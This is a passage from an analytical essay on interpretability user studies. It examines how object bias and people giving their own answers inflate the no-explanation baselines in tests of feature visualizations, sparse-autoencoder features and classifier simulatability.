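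Players largely agreed on which parts to reveal. When the researchers split them into two random groups and compared the groups' maps, the rank correlations were 0.88 in the first experiment and 0.79 in the second. But the maps did not correlate with measures of visual saliency, which suggests that the parts people chose were often different from the parts that catch the eye. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) hid everything in a photograph except the regions that people had marked in a similar way, and found that those regions were enough for others to recognise the object.

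Linsley and colleagues also compared the players' maps with heatmaps for VGG16, a CNN trained to recognise objects. One heatmap method, which traces the network's decision back to individual pixels, gave a correlation of 0.33. Two others gave correlations of 0.10 or less, which were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The parts people considered important therefore predicted what the heatmaps highlighted only weakly at best. All three methods described the same network but gave different results, so some of the mismatch may come from the heatmaps rather than the network.

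How closely human maps match a network's heatmaps depends on the type of image and on what people are asked to do. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, compared a CNN's heatmaps with three kinds of human map: those from people's spontaneous eye movements while they categorised images, those from eye movements they used to point deliberately at relevant areas, and those from areas they selected by hand. For photographs of single objects, the hand-selected areas were most similar to the heatmaps. For indoor scenes, spontaneous eye movements were least similar. For landscapes, which have no distinct object to define the category, the match was equally low for all three.

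These results suggest that deliberate judgements about objects are a better guide to a network than eye movements, when there is an object to judge. The object rule also worked best on pairs with a clear main object. Spontaneous eye movements are a rougher guide partly because people also use them to search. Müller and colleagues point out that people may look where something relevant could have been but was not, and that they can often recognise the kind of scene without moving their eyes.

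How closely heatmaps match where people look also depends on the network. In *Comparing object recognition in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2021), van Dyck and colleagues compared people's fixations with the peaks of heatmaps for two networks. The peaks fell in the same part of the image as the fixations more often for vNet, whose design imitates some features of human vision, than for the more conventional ResNet18.

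Covering parts of an image, as in the occlusion experiment, gives more direct evidence of what a network uses. *Seeing with Humans* (2016) hid one region of a photograph after another and measured how much worse a network became at recognising what the photograph showed. The regions that mattered most for recognising objects overlapped with those that people looked at, with exceptions such as a bench that mattered for the network's recognition but did not attract people's eyes.

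All these comparisons concern a network's final decision about what an image shows, but participants in the occlusion experiment had to predict the response of a single unit, which contributes only a little to that decision. Units in early layers mostly respond to colours and textures, and units in later layers to shapes and objects, so assuming that objects matter should work much better for some units than for others. This assumption can also mislead people when a unit responds to context. Müller and colleagues mention that snow can help a CNN to classify a dog as a husky. If one of the tested units had responded to snow, a participant who kept the dog visible and let the square cover the snow would have chosen the wrong copy.

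## How a shared bias produces correct answers

In the occlusion experiment, protecting the main object would have given the right answer on 63% of trials, and people without reference images scored 60%. A bias can produce such a score even when people know nothing about the unit. The size of the effect depends on how often people act on the bias and how often it happens to be right.

### Reliance and cue validity

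A cue is a property of the answer options that participants can use without knowing anything about the particular unit. One example is which copy leaves more of the main object visible. Reliance, *r*, is the share of trials on which a participant follows the cue instead of guessing. Cue validity, *v*, is the share of trials on which following the cue gives the correct answer.

Suppose that participants are no more likely to follow the cue when it is right than when it is wrong. They follow it on a share *r* of trials and are right on a share *v* of those. On the remaining trials they guess, and half of their guesses are right:

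expected accuracy = *r* × *v* + (1 − *r*) × ½ = ½ + *r*(*v* − ½)

If *v* is above one half, following the cue raises accuracy. A participant who follows a cue with a validity of 70% on half of the trials, and guesses at random on the rest, will score 60% on average. If *v* is exactly one half, the expected score is 50% however often the participant follows the cue. This is true of a preference for the left side, because experimenters randomise the sides. If *v* is below one half, following the cue lowers accuracy. With a validity of 30%, the same participant would score 40% on average.

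Psychologists use a similar formula to study how people judge which of two cities has the larger population. Someone who has heard of only one of the cities can pick that one. *The impact of subjective recognition experiences on recognition heuristic use* (Castela, Kellen and colleagues, 2014) describes a model in which people follow this rule with probability *r* and otherwise use whatever else they know. Replacing that other knowledge with coin tosses gives the formula above.

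A cue's validity depends on the question as well as the options. Filevich, Horn and Kühn (2017), in *Within-person adaptivity in frugal judgments from memory*, gave 99 people the same pairs of cities twice, asking once which city was more populous and once which was closer to Dubai. When a participant recognised only one city of a pair, that city was the more populous one 77% of the time, but the closer one only 45% of the time. Participants adapted, relying on recognition an estimated 79% of the time for population and 22% for distance. Someone who relied on recognition 79% of the time for both questions, and guessed the rest of the time, would have scored about 71% on population and 46% on distance on these pairs.

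Participants in the occlusion experiment had much less chance to adapt, because without reference images only the photograph could suggest that one unit differed from another. If they relied on the main object equally for all units, their accuracy would have varied with how often that cue was right for each unit. For example, if the cue were right on 90% of trials for one unit and 36% for another, an average of 63%, people with a reliance of 77% would score 81% and 39%, an average of 60%. Scores below 50%, like those for the pooling unit in the second module, are therefore to be expected from a bias that is useful on average.

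### Why 60% does not identify the strategy

Rearranging the formula gives the reliance that would explain a given score:

*r* = (accuracy − ½) ÷ (*v* − ½)

An accuracy of 60% and a validity of 63% give an *r* of 0.10 ÷ 0.13, or about 0.77. People who protected the main object on roughly three trials in four and guessed on the rest would have scored 60%.

But 63% is the average score of three judges who each applied the object rule individually. When the judges voted on each pair, the rule was right on 70% of trials, and with that validity *r* falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 0.50. The 63% validity is appropriate if participants each followed their own idea of the main object, and the 70% if they followed an idea that most people would share. Their 60% accuracy is compatible with either. It also has a margin of error, and a true accuracy between 57% and 63% would put *r* between 0.54 and 1 even if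 the validity were known to be 63%.

The formula also doesn't show how reliance varies between people. A reliance of 77% could mean that everyone follows the cue on 77% of trials, or that 77% of people always follow it and the rest always guess.

People could also score 60% without using the cue. Someone who knows the right answer on one trial in five and guesses on the other four has an expected accuracy of 20% + 80% × ½ = 60%.

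### Trials on which the cue misleads

Bias and knowledge lead to different results once the trials are split into two groups. On agreeing trials, the cue points to the correct answer. On conflicting trials, it points to the wrong one. A participant who follows the cue is always right on agreeing trials and always wrong on conflicting ones, and a guess is right half the time on both:

accuracy on agreeing trials = *r* + (1 − *r*) × ½ = (1 + *r*) ÷ 2

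accuracy on conflicting trials = (1 − *r*) × ½ = (1 − *r*) ÷ 2

With *r* at 0.77, accuracy is about 88% on agreeing trials and 12% on conflicting ones. At a validity of 63%, the agreeing trials make up 63% of the total, so the overall score is 0.63 × 88% + 0.37 × 12%, or 60%. The split separates strategies that the overall score cannot:

| Strategy | All trials | Agreeing trials | Conflicting trials |
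|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows a cue with 60% validity | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows a cue with 63% validity on 77% of trials | 60% | 88% | 12% |
| Follows a cue with 70% validity on 50% of trials | 60% | 75% | 25% |
| Knows the answer on one trial in five | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The test for bias compares accuracy on trials where the cue points to the right answer with accuracy on trials where it points to the wrong one. The difference equals the rate at which people rely on the cue, regardless of how often the cue is right. In a two-choice task, if people only follow the cue or guess, the unweighted average of the two accuracies is 50%. A higher average means that they also know something the cue does not supply.

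A large gap for the object rule would not prove that participants were thinking about objects, because someone who protected the most colourful patch would often protect the main object too. Similarly, Castela and colleagues point out that people who choose the city they recognise may do so because of something else they know about it, which usually favours the same city.

Zimmermann and colleagues did not analyse the object rule trial by trial, but their agreement figures allow a rough check. If a participant follows a rule on a share *r* of trials and guesses on the rest, the expected Cohen's kappa between participant and rule is *r*. None of the average kappas was above 0.40, so the choices are consistent with participants following the variance rule on at most 40% of trials. Because that rule is correct 63% of the time, following it on 40% of trials would produce an accuracy of about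 55%, which accounts for about half of the ten percentage points above chance.

Agreement between participants indirectly limits how often they could have followed the object rule. If two people each follow the same cue on a share *r* of trials, their expected kappa is *r*². Following the rule on 77% of trials would give a kappa of 0.59, well above any the researchers found, while 50% would give 0.25. So 77% is realistic only if participants often disagreed about which object was the main one, as the three judges did. The 50% figure fits the data more easily.

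The public data make a direct test possible. By the previous section's estimate, the judges' vote was wrong on about 25 of the 122 pairs with a clear main object. Five people without reference images judged each pair, which gives about 125 answers on these conflicting trials. If people followed the object half of the time, about 25% of those answers should be correct. If their 60% accuracy came from knowledge unrelated to objects, about 60% should be correct. A sample of 125 answers would be enough to distinguish these two results.

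The same split can show how an explanation helps. Suppose that reference images taught people nothing about individual units but made them think harder about objects, so that they followed a cue with 70% validity on 85% of trials instead of 50%. Their accuracy would rise from 60% to 67%, matching the improvement with photographs in the experiment, but their accuracy on conflicting trials would fall from 25% to about 8%. An explanation that tells people what a unit responds to should raise accuracy on those trials. Participants agreed with one another far too little for greater reliance on the cue to account for the whole improvement, but it could account for part of it.

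Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used this reasoning in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a study in which large language models, instead of people, predicted the outputs of text classifiers. The obvious cue is the text's true label, since a good classifier usually gives it. The researchers chose test texts so that the classifier was right on exactly half of them, which set the validity of this cue to 50%. The language models still scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes.

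Even if a language model matched all of the classifier's correct outputs, it would also have to match 40% of the errors to score 70%. A model that always gave the true label would match none of them. The language models probably misread some of the same texts as the classifier, which is another shared bias. Balancing the trials for one cue therefore does not guarantee a baseline of 50%. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra texts that the classifier gets wrong, because those texts show how it differs from a reader who knows the right answer.

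### Why protecting the object usually works

The object cue has a validity above one half partly because of the photographs that networks are trained on. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured the bounding boxes of labelled objects in ImageNet. Most of the objects were near the centre, few were in the corners, and on average they took up about half of the image. A network trained to name these objects will learn many patterns that belong to them.

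Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, give a rough estimate of how often a network's most predictive units respond to the main object in an image. They took a network trained on ImageNet to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input and found the five units in its second-to-last layer that best predicted each of the 1,000 classes. For each class-unit pair, crowdworkers looked at strongly activating images and heatmaps and decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. A majority chose the main object for 4,370 of the 5,000 pairs, or 87%.

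The figure for the units in the occlusion experiment is probably lower. Singla and colleagues studied only units close to the network's final decision, but most of the 18 units in the experiment were in earlier layers, which respond more to colours and textures. The object rule is also less reliable because each square hid only 16% of the photograph. When an object fills half the photograph, both squares can lie on it, and the square that hides less of the object may still cover the part the unit responds to.

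The experimenters' choice of test images probably raised the validity too. Every photograph activated its unit strongly, so it contained plenty of whatever the unit responds to. If that was part of an object, the object was probably easy to see. The experimenters then put one square where it lowered the activation most, which would usually be over that part. In a random photograph containing little that the unit responds to, neither square would change the activation much, and the correct answer would depend on details unrelated to the main object. In later experiments, researchers deliberately changed the validity of cues by selecting images differently.

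Even for a single unit, the cue can be valid in some photographs and not in others. Singla and colleagues show a unit that seems to respond to mountains. A person who protects the main object would be right about this unit in a photograph from the class "volcano", where the mountain is the main object, but wrong in one from the class "marmot", where the mountain is the background.

### Does a valid bias count as understanding?

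One could object that a bias which is usually right is not a bias. People who assume that an image classifier responds to objects are correct about most of the units that Singla and colleagues examined, and this belief helps them make predictions that are right more often than not. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a similar reading of their own results in a footnote. The saliency rule matched participants' choices better than the other rules they compared, and they write that this can be seen as confirming that the network learned to look at the important part of the image. On this view, subtracting the 60% from people's scores removes credit for some of what they understand.

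The objection is correct that people without reference images know something, but this is general knowledge that networks like this one tend to use objects. An explanation of a unit is supposed to convey what that particular unit responds to. The two kinds of knowledge can lead to different answers when the same photograph appears in trials for different units.

A photograph of a dog on grass might strongly activate two units, one that responds to dogs' heads and one that responds to grass. Participants see two copies of it, one with a square over the head and one with a square over the grass. The correct answer is the copy with the head visible for the first unit and the copy with the grass visible for the second. Someone without an explanation sees the same images in both trials and has no reason to answer differently, so an answer based on general knowledge will be right for one unit and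 wrong for the other. Getting both right requires information about the individual units. If all trials came in pairs like this, any cue in the images would have a validity of one half.

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) makes a more abstract version of this argument about feature visualizations. For every function that an observer interprets correctly, the same family contains another that the observer gets wrong. People can still score above 50% on real networks, because training produces some functions much more often than others, and assumptions that fit the common ones will succeed more often than they fail. This success comes from the mix of units in the test.

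Research on first impressions has dealt with the same problem. People can describe a stranger's personality fairly accurately just by describing a typical person, because most people are fairly typical. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* therefore separates normative accuracy, which comes from knowing what people are generally like, from distinctive accuracy, which comes from knowing how this person differs from the average. In *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions*, the regression weight linking impressions to the average personality profile was 0.64, while the weight for the person's own distinctive profile was 0.12. For traits that are hard to observe, the weight for the average profile was 0.85. A high weight for the average profile is little evidence that strangers revealed much about themselves.

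Knowledge of the particular case is most useful when a model does not behave as people expect. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Someone who expects the model to refuse dangerous requests might predict many of its responses correctly, but they would be wrong about a request for a bath bomb recipe, which the model would refuse, and a request for instructions on poisoning someone, which it would answer. These conflicting trials are also the cases that a person checking the model's safety would most want to know about.

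Whether to subtract the baseline therefore depends on the question. The 67% figure measures how well people can predict a network with reference photographs at hand, regardless of where their knowledge came from. Measuring what the photographs taught them requires subtracting the 60% baseline.

However, subtracting the baseline can miss a benefit of the explanation. A participant may correctly assume that a unit responds to the dog's head in a photograph, and then see nine reference photographs of dogs' heads. Their answer stays the same, but they now have evidence for it. Accuracy doesn't measure this change, although a confidence rating might.

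## How the choice of images raises or lowers the no-explanation baseline

People who see no explanation probably bring similar assumptions to every test, but how often those assumptions are right depends on the images. Two studies that built on the work of Zimmermann and colleagues show how large this effect can be. In a pilot for one study, people without an explanation were right on 83% of trials, so the researchers changed where they put the squares. In the other, people still scored up to 60% after the researchers replaced the reference images that showed what the unit responded to.

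### Units that stand for whole objects

Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced MACO, a feature visualization method, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). The method treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine grain. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its light and dark bands). In deep networks, the usual optimization makes fine-grained waves much stronger than they are in real photographs, so the resulting images are hard to interpret. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases. It can also add a transparency mask that fades out the areas that mattered least during the optimization.

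To test whether the new images helped people, Fel and colleagues adapted the occlusion task of Zimmermann and colleagues. They used two CNNs, VGG16 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The original experiment had tested units inside the network, but Fel and colleagues tested units in the output layer, each of which stands for a class of object the network can recognize. They used 19 classes, including peacock, hot dog, cowboy boot and broccoli.

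With such units, object bias nearly always leads to the right answer. For example, in a photograph of a peacock on a lawn, the square that lowers the activation of the "peacock" unit most will cover part of the peacock, and the square that leaves the activation highest will probably cover grass. A participant who assumes the machine responds to the bird will choose correctly without knowing which unit the trial is about.

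Fel and colleagues first ran a pilot with 42 people, placing the squares as in the original experiment. Participants who saw no visualizations answered 83% of trials correctly on average. The researchers had noticed that the square in the correct copy often fell on the background, "making the task trivial".

The formula from the previous section assumes that people either follow a cue or guess, so their expected accuracy cannot be higher than the cue's validity. A score of 83% therefore requires a validity of at least 83%. In the original experiment, the validity of the object rule was only 63% to 70%.

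A baseline of 83% also means that even a perfect explanation could add only 17 percentage points. On most trials, a person who had learned a lot from an explanation would give the same answer as a person who had seen none.

### Moving one of the squares

For the main study, Fel and colleagues left one square at the position where it lowered the activation most. They put the other square on an object of a different class in the same photograph, or on a different part of the same object.

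Suppose a photograph shows a hot dog next to a mug, and a square covers the hot dog in one copy and the mug in the other. Participants can no longer answer by choosing the copy that leaves the object visible, because each copy hides one of the two objects. They can answer if they see a visualization that looks like a hot dog. If the photograph shows only a peacock, the square might cover its head in one copy and its tail in the other. Recognising a peacock in the visualization is not enough, because participants have to work out which part of the peacock matters more to the network.

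The new positions should make the object cue less valid, but they don't guarantee a baseline of 50%. The hot dog may be larger than the mug and closer to the centre, which may lead people to choose the copy that leaves it uncovered. The redesign also moves the square in the correct copy away from the position that leaves the activation highest, so the two copies may differ less in activation than before. The baseline now depends partly on which other object or part the researchers covered.

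The researchers randomly assigned the main study's 191 participants to four groups. One group saw visualizations made with the older method of Olah and colleagues, one saw MACO images with the transparency mask, one saw MACO images without it, and a control group saw no visualizations. The visualizations appeared four at a time on the left of the screen, which stayed empty for the control group, and the researchers told that group not to worry about this. Everyone did six practice trials with feedback and then 57 trials without it, one for each combination of class and network, and never saw the same photograph twice.

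Fel and colleagues excluded 17 of 191 participants for scoring significantly below chance, which on 57 trials probably means 21 or fewer correct answers. If all 191 had guessed, only about six would have scored that low, so some of the 17 must have been systematically wrong. They may have misread the question and chosen the copy in which the square hid the important part.

This exclusion is harder to justify for the control group. People without visualizations can also score far below 50% because their assumptions are misleading, and a no-explanation baseline should include them. For example, if 44 control participants averaged 60% and another four, who were excluded, averaged 30%, including those four would lower the baseline to 57.5%. The paper does not give the number of exclusions in each group, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the exclusion could only have raised the baseline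 and made the visualizations look less useful.

### What the visualizations added

The paper reports the gains in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. These odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to odds of 3. A gain of 0.69 in log-odds doubles the odds.

Compared with the control group, the log-odds of a correct answer were 0.69 higher with masked MACO images and 0.92 higher with unmasked ones. The gain in percentage points depends on the baseline, which the paper shows only in a graph. These effects would raise accuracy from 60% to about 75% and 79%, but from the pilot's 83% to only about 91% and 92%.

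Fel and colleagues' conclusion that the older visualizations do not help people understand deeper models goes further than their data. The benefit was not significant, but the masked MACO group was 0.69 above the control group and 0.43 above the group with older visualizations, so the older visualizations had an estimated gain of 0.26. If its standard error is about 0.13, as in the other comparisons, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.5. The rise from 60% to 67% in the original occlusion experiment corresponds to 0.30, so the two studies roughly agree on how much the older method helps, although only the original one found a significant effect.

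Participants also did worse on the ViT than on ResNet50 (by 0.49) and VGG16 (by 0.35), and Fel and colleagues described the ViT as the hardest of the three to interpret. These differences are averages over all four groups, including the one that saw no visualizations. The statistical model held the gap between networks constant across groups. If it really was constant, the ViT trials were harder even without an explanation, and the gap is little evidence about the visualizations. A version that let the gap vary between groups fitted the data almost as well, so the study can't show whether the gap was the same in every group.

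### Ruling out the wrong photograph

The two-photograph task has a different weakness. Participants who also see weakly activating reference images can recognise the wrong answer and pick the other one, without recognising what the unit responds to.

Colin and colleagues illustrate this with a trial from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's 2023 comparison of nine models. The weakly activating reference images show corn, and so does one of the query images. A participant can rule out that image and choose the other knowing only that the unit is not a corn detector.

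Zimmermann and colleagues selected images for that comparison in a way that makes elimination easier. They ranked ImageNet photographs by activation, used the top 180 as candidates for the strongly activating reference images, and took query images from the next 20. They did the same at the bottom of the ranking. The wrong answer therefore ranks just above the weakly activating reference images and may well look like them.

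Participants also learned after every trial whether they had been right. This feedback could teach them that elimination works, though not about any particular unit, because no unit appeared twice in a session. Some participants in the earlier study by Borowski and colleagues described this strategy, saying that the choice was trivial if they could easily identify the weakly activating query image. Their comments prompted a second experiment, in which accuracy was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph as reference and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Some of that increase must come from having more photographs of both kinds, so it does not measure the effect of elimination alone.

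Colin and colleagues tested elimination more directly on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around place 25,000 of 50,000, which reveal little or nothing about the unit. If people could solve the task only by understanding what the unit responds to, they should now have scored 50%.

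For ResNet-50, 62 participants were right on 60.0% of 2,480 trials (95% interval 58.1–62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants were right on 53.6% of 1,840 trials (51.3–55.9%). If people beat chance only by ruling out the wrong image, they would have done so on 20% of trials for ResNet-50 and about 7% for ViT-B/32, and guessed on the rest.

These intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they treat every answer as independent even though each person gave 40. That matters most for ViT-B/32, whose interval starts just above 50%. Colin and colleagues concluded that raw scores from this task are not comparable between networks, and that correcting for the baselines would reverse the ranking of these two networks.

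### Why the 60% is not a pure no-explanation baseline

Participants in this control experiment still saw half of the original explanation, the nine weakly activating photographs, so their 60% score reflects both their prior assumptions and what they learned from those photographs. In the study by Borowski and colleagues, participants scored near chance when they saw no reference images. This suggests that most of the 10 points above chance in the control experiment came from the weakly activating photographs, although Borowski and colleagues' study was small and used a different network. Colin and colleagues did not include a group that saw no reference images, which would have separated the two influences.

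Whether elimination is a flaw depends on the unit. Borowski and colleagues describe a unit in an early layer whose two sets of reference photographs differed in whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical. Someone who sees only that unit's weakly activating set learns a good deal about it and shows some understanding by choosing the query image with the other kind of stripes, whereas someone who rules out the corn has learned almost nothing. Subtracting the 60% treats these cases alike. The result measures how much the strongly activating photographs help people who already have the weakly activating ones, which is less than how much both sets together help people who have neither.

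The control could also underestimate what people can do by elimination. The task presented the middle-ranking photographs as examples of what the unit responds to. People who believed this would have looked for a pattern that did not exist, and may sometimes have rejected a correct answer they had reached by elimination. They might have scored higher if the task had shown an empty space instead of these photographs.

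In the 2023 comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder for two models by choosing less extreme query images while keeping the same reference images. Even the smallest change, to query images around the 99th percentile of activations, reduced accuracy sharply with natural reference images and almost to chance with feature visualizations. The researchers took this as a sign that people understand little of a unit's overall behaviour. But a less extreme wrong answer is also likely to look less like the weakly activating reference images, which makes it harder to eliminate. The experiment had no control condition at any level of difficulty, so it can't show how much this contributed to the drop.

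### Clicking instead of choosing

Colin and colleagues addressed this problem with a new task in which participants see one new photograph and click where they think a feature appears. The task removes the second photograph, which participants could rule out, and the weakly activating reference images.

They also replaced single units with features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. They did this because one unit often responds to several unrelated things, while each feature should correspond to a single concept. For every feature, participants saw a MACO visualization, nine strongly activating photographs, and nine heatmaps showing where the feature was active in those photographs.

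The researchers scored each click with another heatmap, which they calculated for the new photograph using a method called RISE. Let *p* be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than the one at the clicked spot, and let *p*<sub>μ</sub> be the same share for the heatmap's average value. Then:

- if *p* is below *p*<sub>μ</sub>, score = ½ × *p* ÷ *p*<sub>μ</sub>
- otherwise, score = ½ + ½ × (*p* − *p*<sub>μ</sub>) ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>μ</sub>)

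A click scores 1 on the strongest spot, 0.5 on a spot with average activation, and close to 0 on the weakest spot. If 70% of the pixels are at or below the average, a click on a spot that ranks above 85% of the pixels scores 0.75.

Colin and colleagues tested two supervised vision transformers, which had learned from labelled images, and four foundation models, which had learned more general representations from unlabelled or captioned images. As a check, they scored the same clicks again using heatmaps from another method, HSIC. The median scores, multiplied by 100, were:

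| Model | Training | Score with RISE | Score with HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | supervised | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | supervised | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 | 64.9 |

Their main conclusion is that people find the features of foundation models harder to interpret than those of a supervised model of the same size. ViT-B scored highest with both kinds of heatmap, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4 when the researchers switched to HSIC. The smaller supervised model scored lower than both CLIP and DINOv3.

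Models whose features were active in small, confined areas tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the six models. A model's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs did not predict its score.

### Does the new score exclude object bias?

The scoring formula fixes 0.5 as the score for a spot with average activation. Colin and colleagues call this chance, but it is not generally the expected score of someone who clicks at random. A random click is equally likely to have any value of *p* between 0 and 1. It falls below *p*<sub>μ</sub> with probability *p*<sub>μ</sub> and then scores ¼ on average, and otherwise it scores ¾ on average:

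expected score = *p*<sub>μ</sub> × ¼ + (1 − *p*<sub>μ</sub>) × ¾ = ¾ − ½*p*<sub>μ</sub>

Random clicks score 0.5 only if half of the pixels are at or below the average. When a feature is active in a small area, most pixels are below the average. If the share at or below it, *p*<sub>μ</sub>, is 0.7, random clicks score 0.40. This lower score puts models with focused features at a slight disadvantage, so it cannot explain why they did better.

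Object bias is a more serious problem, because people who have no idea what a feature responds to do not click at random and will probably click on the main object. Suppose the object fills a quarter of the photograph and the feature is more active there than anywhere else. With *p*<sub>μ</sub> at 0.7, clicking anywhere on the object gives an average score of 0.79. Even if the feature is active elsewhere on one trial in five, and the object then contains none of the most active quarter of the photograph, someone who always clicked on the object would have a median score of about 0.74, higher than the scores of SigLIP and DINOv2. The numbers in this example are invented, but they show that the formula corrects for differences between heatmaps and not for people's assumptions.

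The way Colin and colleagues selected features probably makes the object a more reliable cue. They took one photograph from each of 559 broader ImageNet categories and picked the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of it, leaving out features that were active on more than 10% of image patches. The features that matter most for classifying an object are often on the object itself, as Singla and colleagues found for the network they studied.

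The cue may also be more valid for some models than for others. Supervised models learn to name the labelled object, so their most important features may be on it more often. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models tend to mix local content with the wider scene. If so, a person who always clicked on the main object would score higher on the supervised models, and part of the gap in the table could appear even if people saw no explanations.

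Colin and colleagues were aware that people might focus on the object, so their instructions warned that the features "are not necessarily about the main object in the image". A warning can make people rely less on the object, but it doesn't change how often the object is the right place to click. Scoring the clicks with a second kind of heatmap doesn't help either, because if the feature is on the object, a click there will score well with both kinds.

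Some of their other results suggest that object bias is not the whole explanation. They measured how closely the image regions that mattered to each model matched the regions that people attend to. The closeness of this match had almost no relation to the click scores (a rank correlation of 0.14), but with only six models, this result is very uncertain. In a separate task, participants described features in their own words, and the researchers compared the descriptions with small crops around the most active spots. This comparison tends to favour descriptions more specific than the name of the main object. Models that scored well on clicking also tended to score well on this task.

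A group that clicked on the same photographs without seeing explanations would provide the missing baseline, but neither the main text nor the appendices report such a group. The appendices describe the control experiment with middle-ranking photographs, but it used the old two-photograph task, so its baselines do not apply to clicking.

The existing clicks could provide a rough substitute, because the researchers selected three features for each photograph. They could score each participant's click for one feature against the heatmaps of the other two. Someone who always clicked on the main object would score about equally well on all three heatmaps, while someone who had understood the explanation should score best on the right one. The difference would underestimate what people had learned whenever the three features were active in the same place.

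## Predicting a model's answer by giving one's own

Object bias helps people when they have to identify which part of an image matters. In many other tests, people have to predict a model's answer, and they can beat chance more simply by answering the question themselves. Someone predicting whether a model will classify a film review as positive can read the review, decide that it is positive, and give that as the prediction. If the person and the model are both usually right, they will usually agree, so the person will score well while knowing nothing about the model except that it is usually right.

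### How often two good answerers agree

Suppose that each question has two possible answers. A model gives the correct one with probability *a*, a person gives the correct one with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. If the person offers their own answer as a prediction, it will match the model's when both are right, which has probability *ah*. It will also match when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. That has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*), so:

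agreement = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

If a model is right on 90% of questions and a person is right on 95%, their expected agreement is 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%. An experimenter who compared that score with the 50% expected from guessing would credit the explanation with 36 percentage points that people could have scored without it.

In practice, questions that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. If *c* is the share of questions that both the model and a person get wrong, they are both right on a share *a* + *h* − 1 + *c* and agree on *a* + *h* − 1 + 2*c*. In the example, *c* can range from 0 to 5%, so agreement ranges from 85% to 95%. Shared mistakes push it towards the top of that range.

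Experimenters can remove most of this advantage by choosing test questions so that the model is right on exactly half of them, as some who work with images also do. When *a* is ½, the formula becomes ½*h* + ½(1 − *h*), which equals ½ for any *h*. Experts and careless readers who give their own answers can then both expect to score 50%.

However, this only works if people are equally accurate on both halves of the test. Let *h*<sub>c</sub> be their accuracy on the questions the model got right and *h*<sub>w</sub> their accuracy on those it got wrong. Their expected score is:

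½*h*<sub>c</sub> + ½(1 − *h*<sub>w</sub>) = ½ + ½(*h*<sub>c</sub> − *h*<sub>w</sub>)

A classifier and a hurried reader may both misclassify a sarcastic review. On a test where the model got half the reviews wrong, someone who is right on 95% of the reviews it got right and 75% of those it got wrong will correctly predict 60% of its answers by giving their own. A reader who is always right would predict only 50%, because their answer would differ from the model's whenever the model was wrong.

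After balancing, a model that gets one question in ten wrong in normal use gets half the test questions wrong. The score therefore mostly measures whether people can tell when the model will be wrong. It doesn't estimate how often they would predict its answers correctly in normal use.

### Students predicting two classifiers

Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiment to stop people from predicting a model's answers simply by giving their own. They trained one neural network to classify excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were right on 81% and 83% of new cases. By the formula above, someone who judged 95% of the reviews correctly could have predicted the first network's answer on 78% of them without balancing.

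The researchers therefore used equal numbers of correct positive, incorrect positive, correct negative and incorrect negative outputs. Half of the outputs were therefore positive, so always answering "positive" would do no better than chance. A screening test checked that participants understood the balancing. Those who did would know that their own opinion of a review was a poor guide to the model's output.

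The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, with different data and a different explanation method. The analysis covers 39 tests with 2,166 responses.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the network's outputs. They then put these away and predicted the network's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Afterward they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its correct label and the network's output. They predicted the output for an edited version of the input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The edit changed the output half of the time, so always predicting no change would have scored 50%.

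Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the features that counted most for or against an output. Anchor gives a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output almost always stays the same. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision boundary method shows a series of edits that would reverse the output. The fifth kind, a composite, combines the other four.

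The table gives accuracy without explanations and the change, in percentage points, when explanations are added. The first two result columns split the responses by type of data, and the last two split the same responses by type of test.

| | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
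| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

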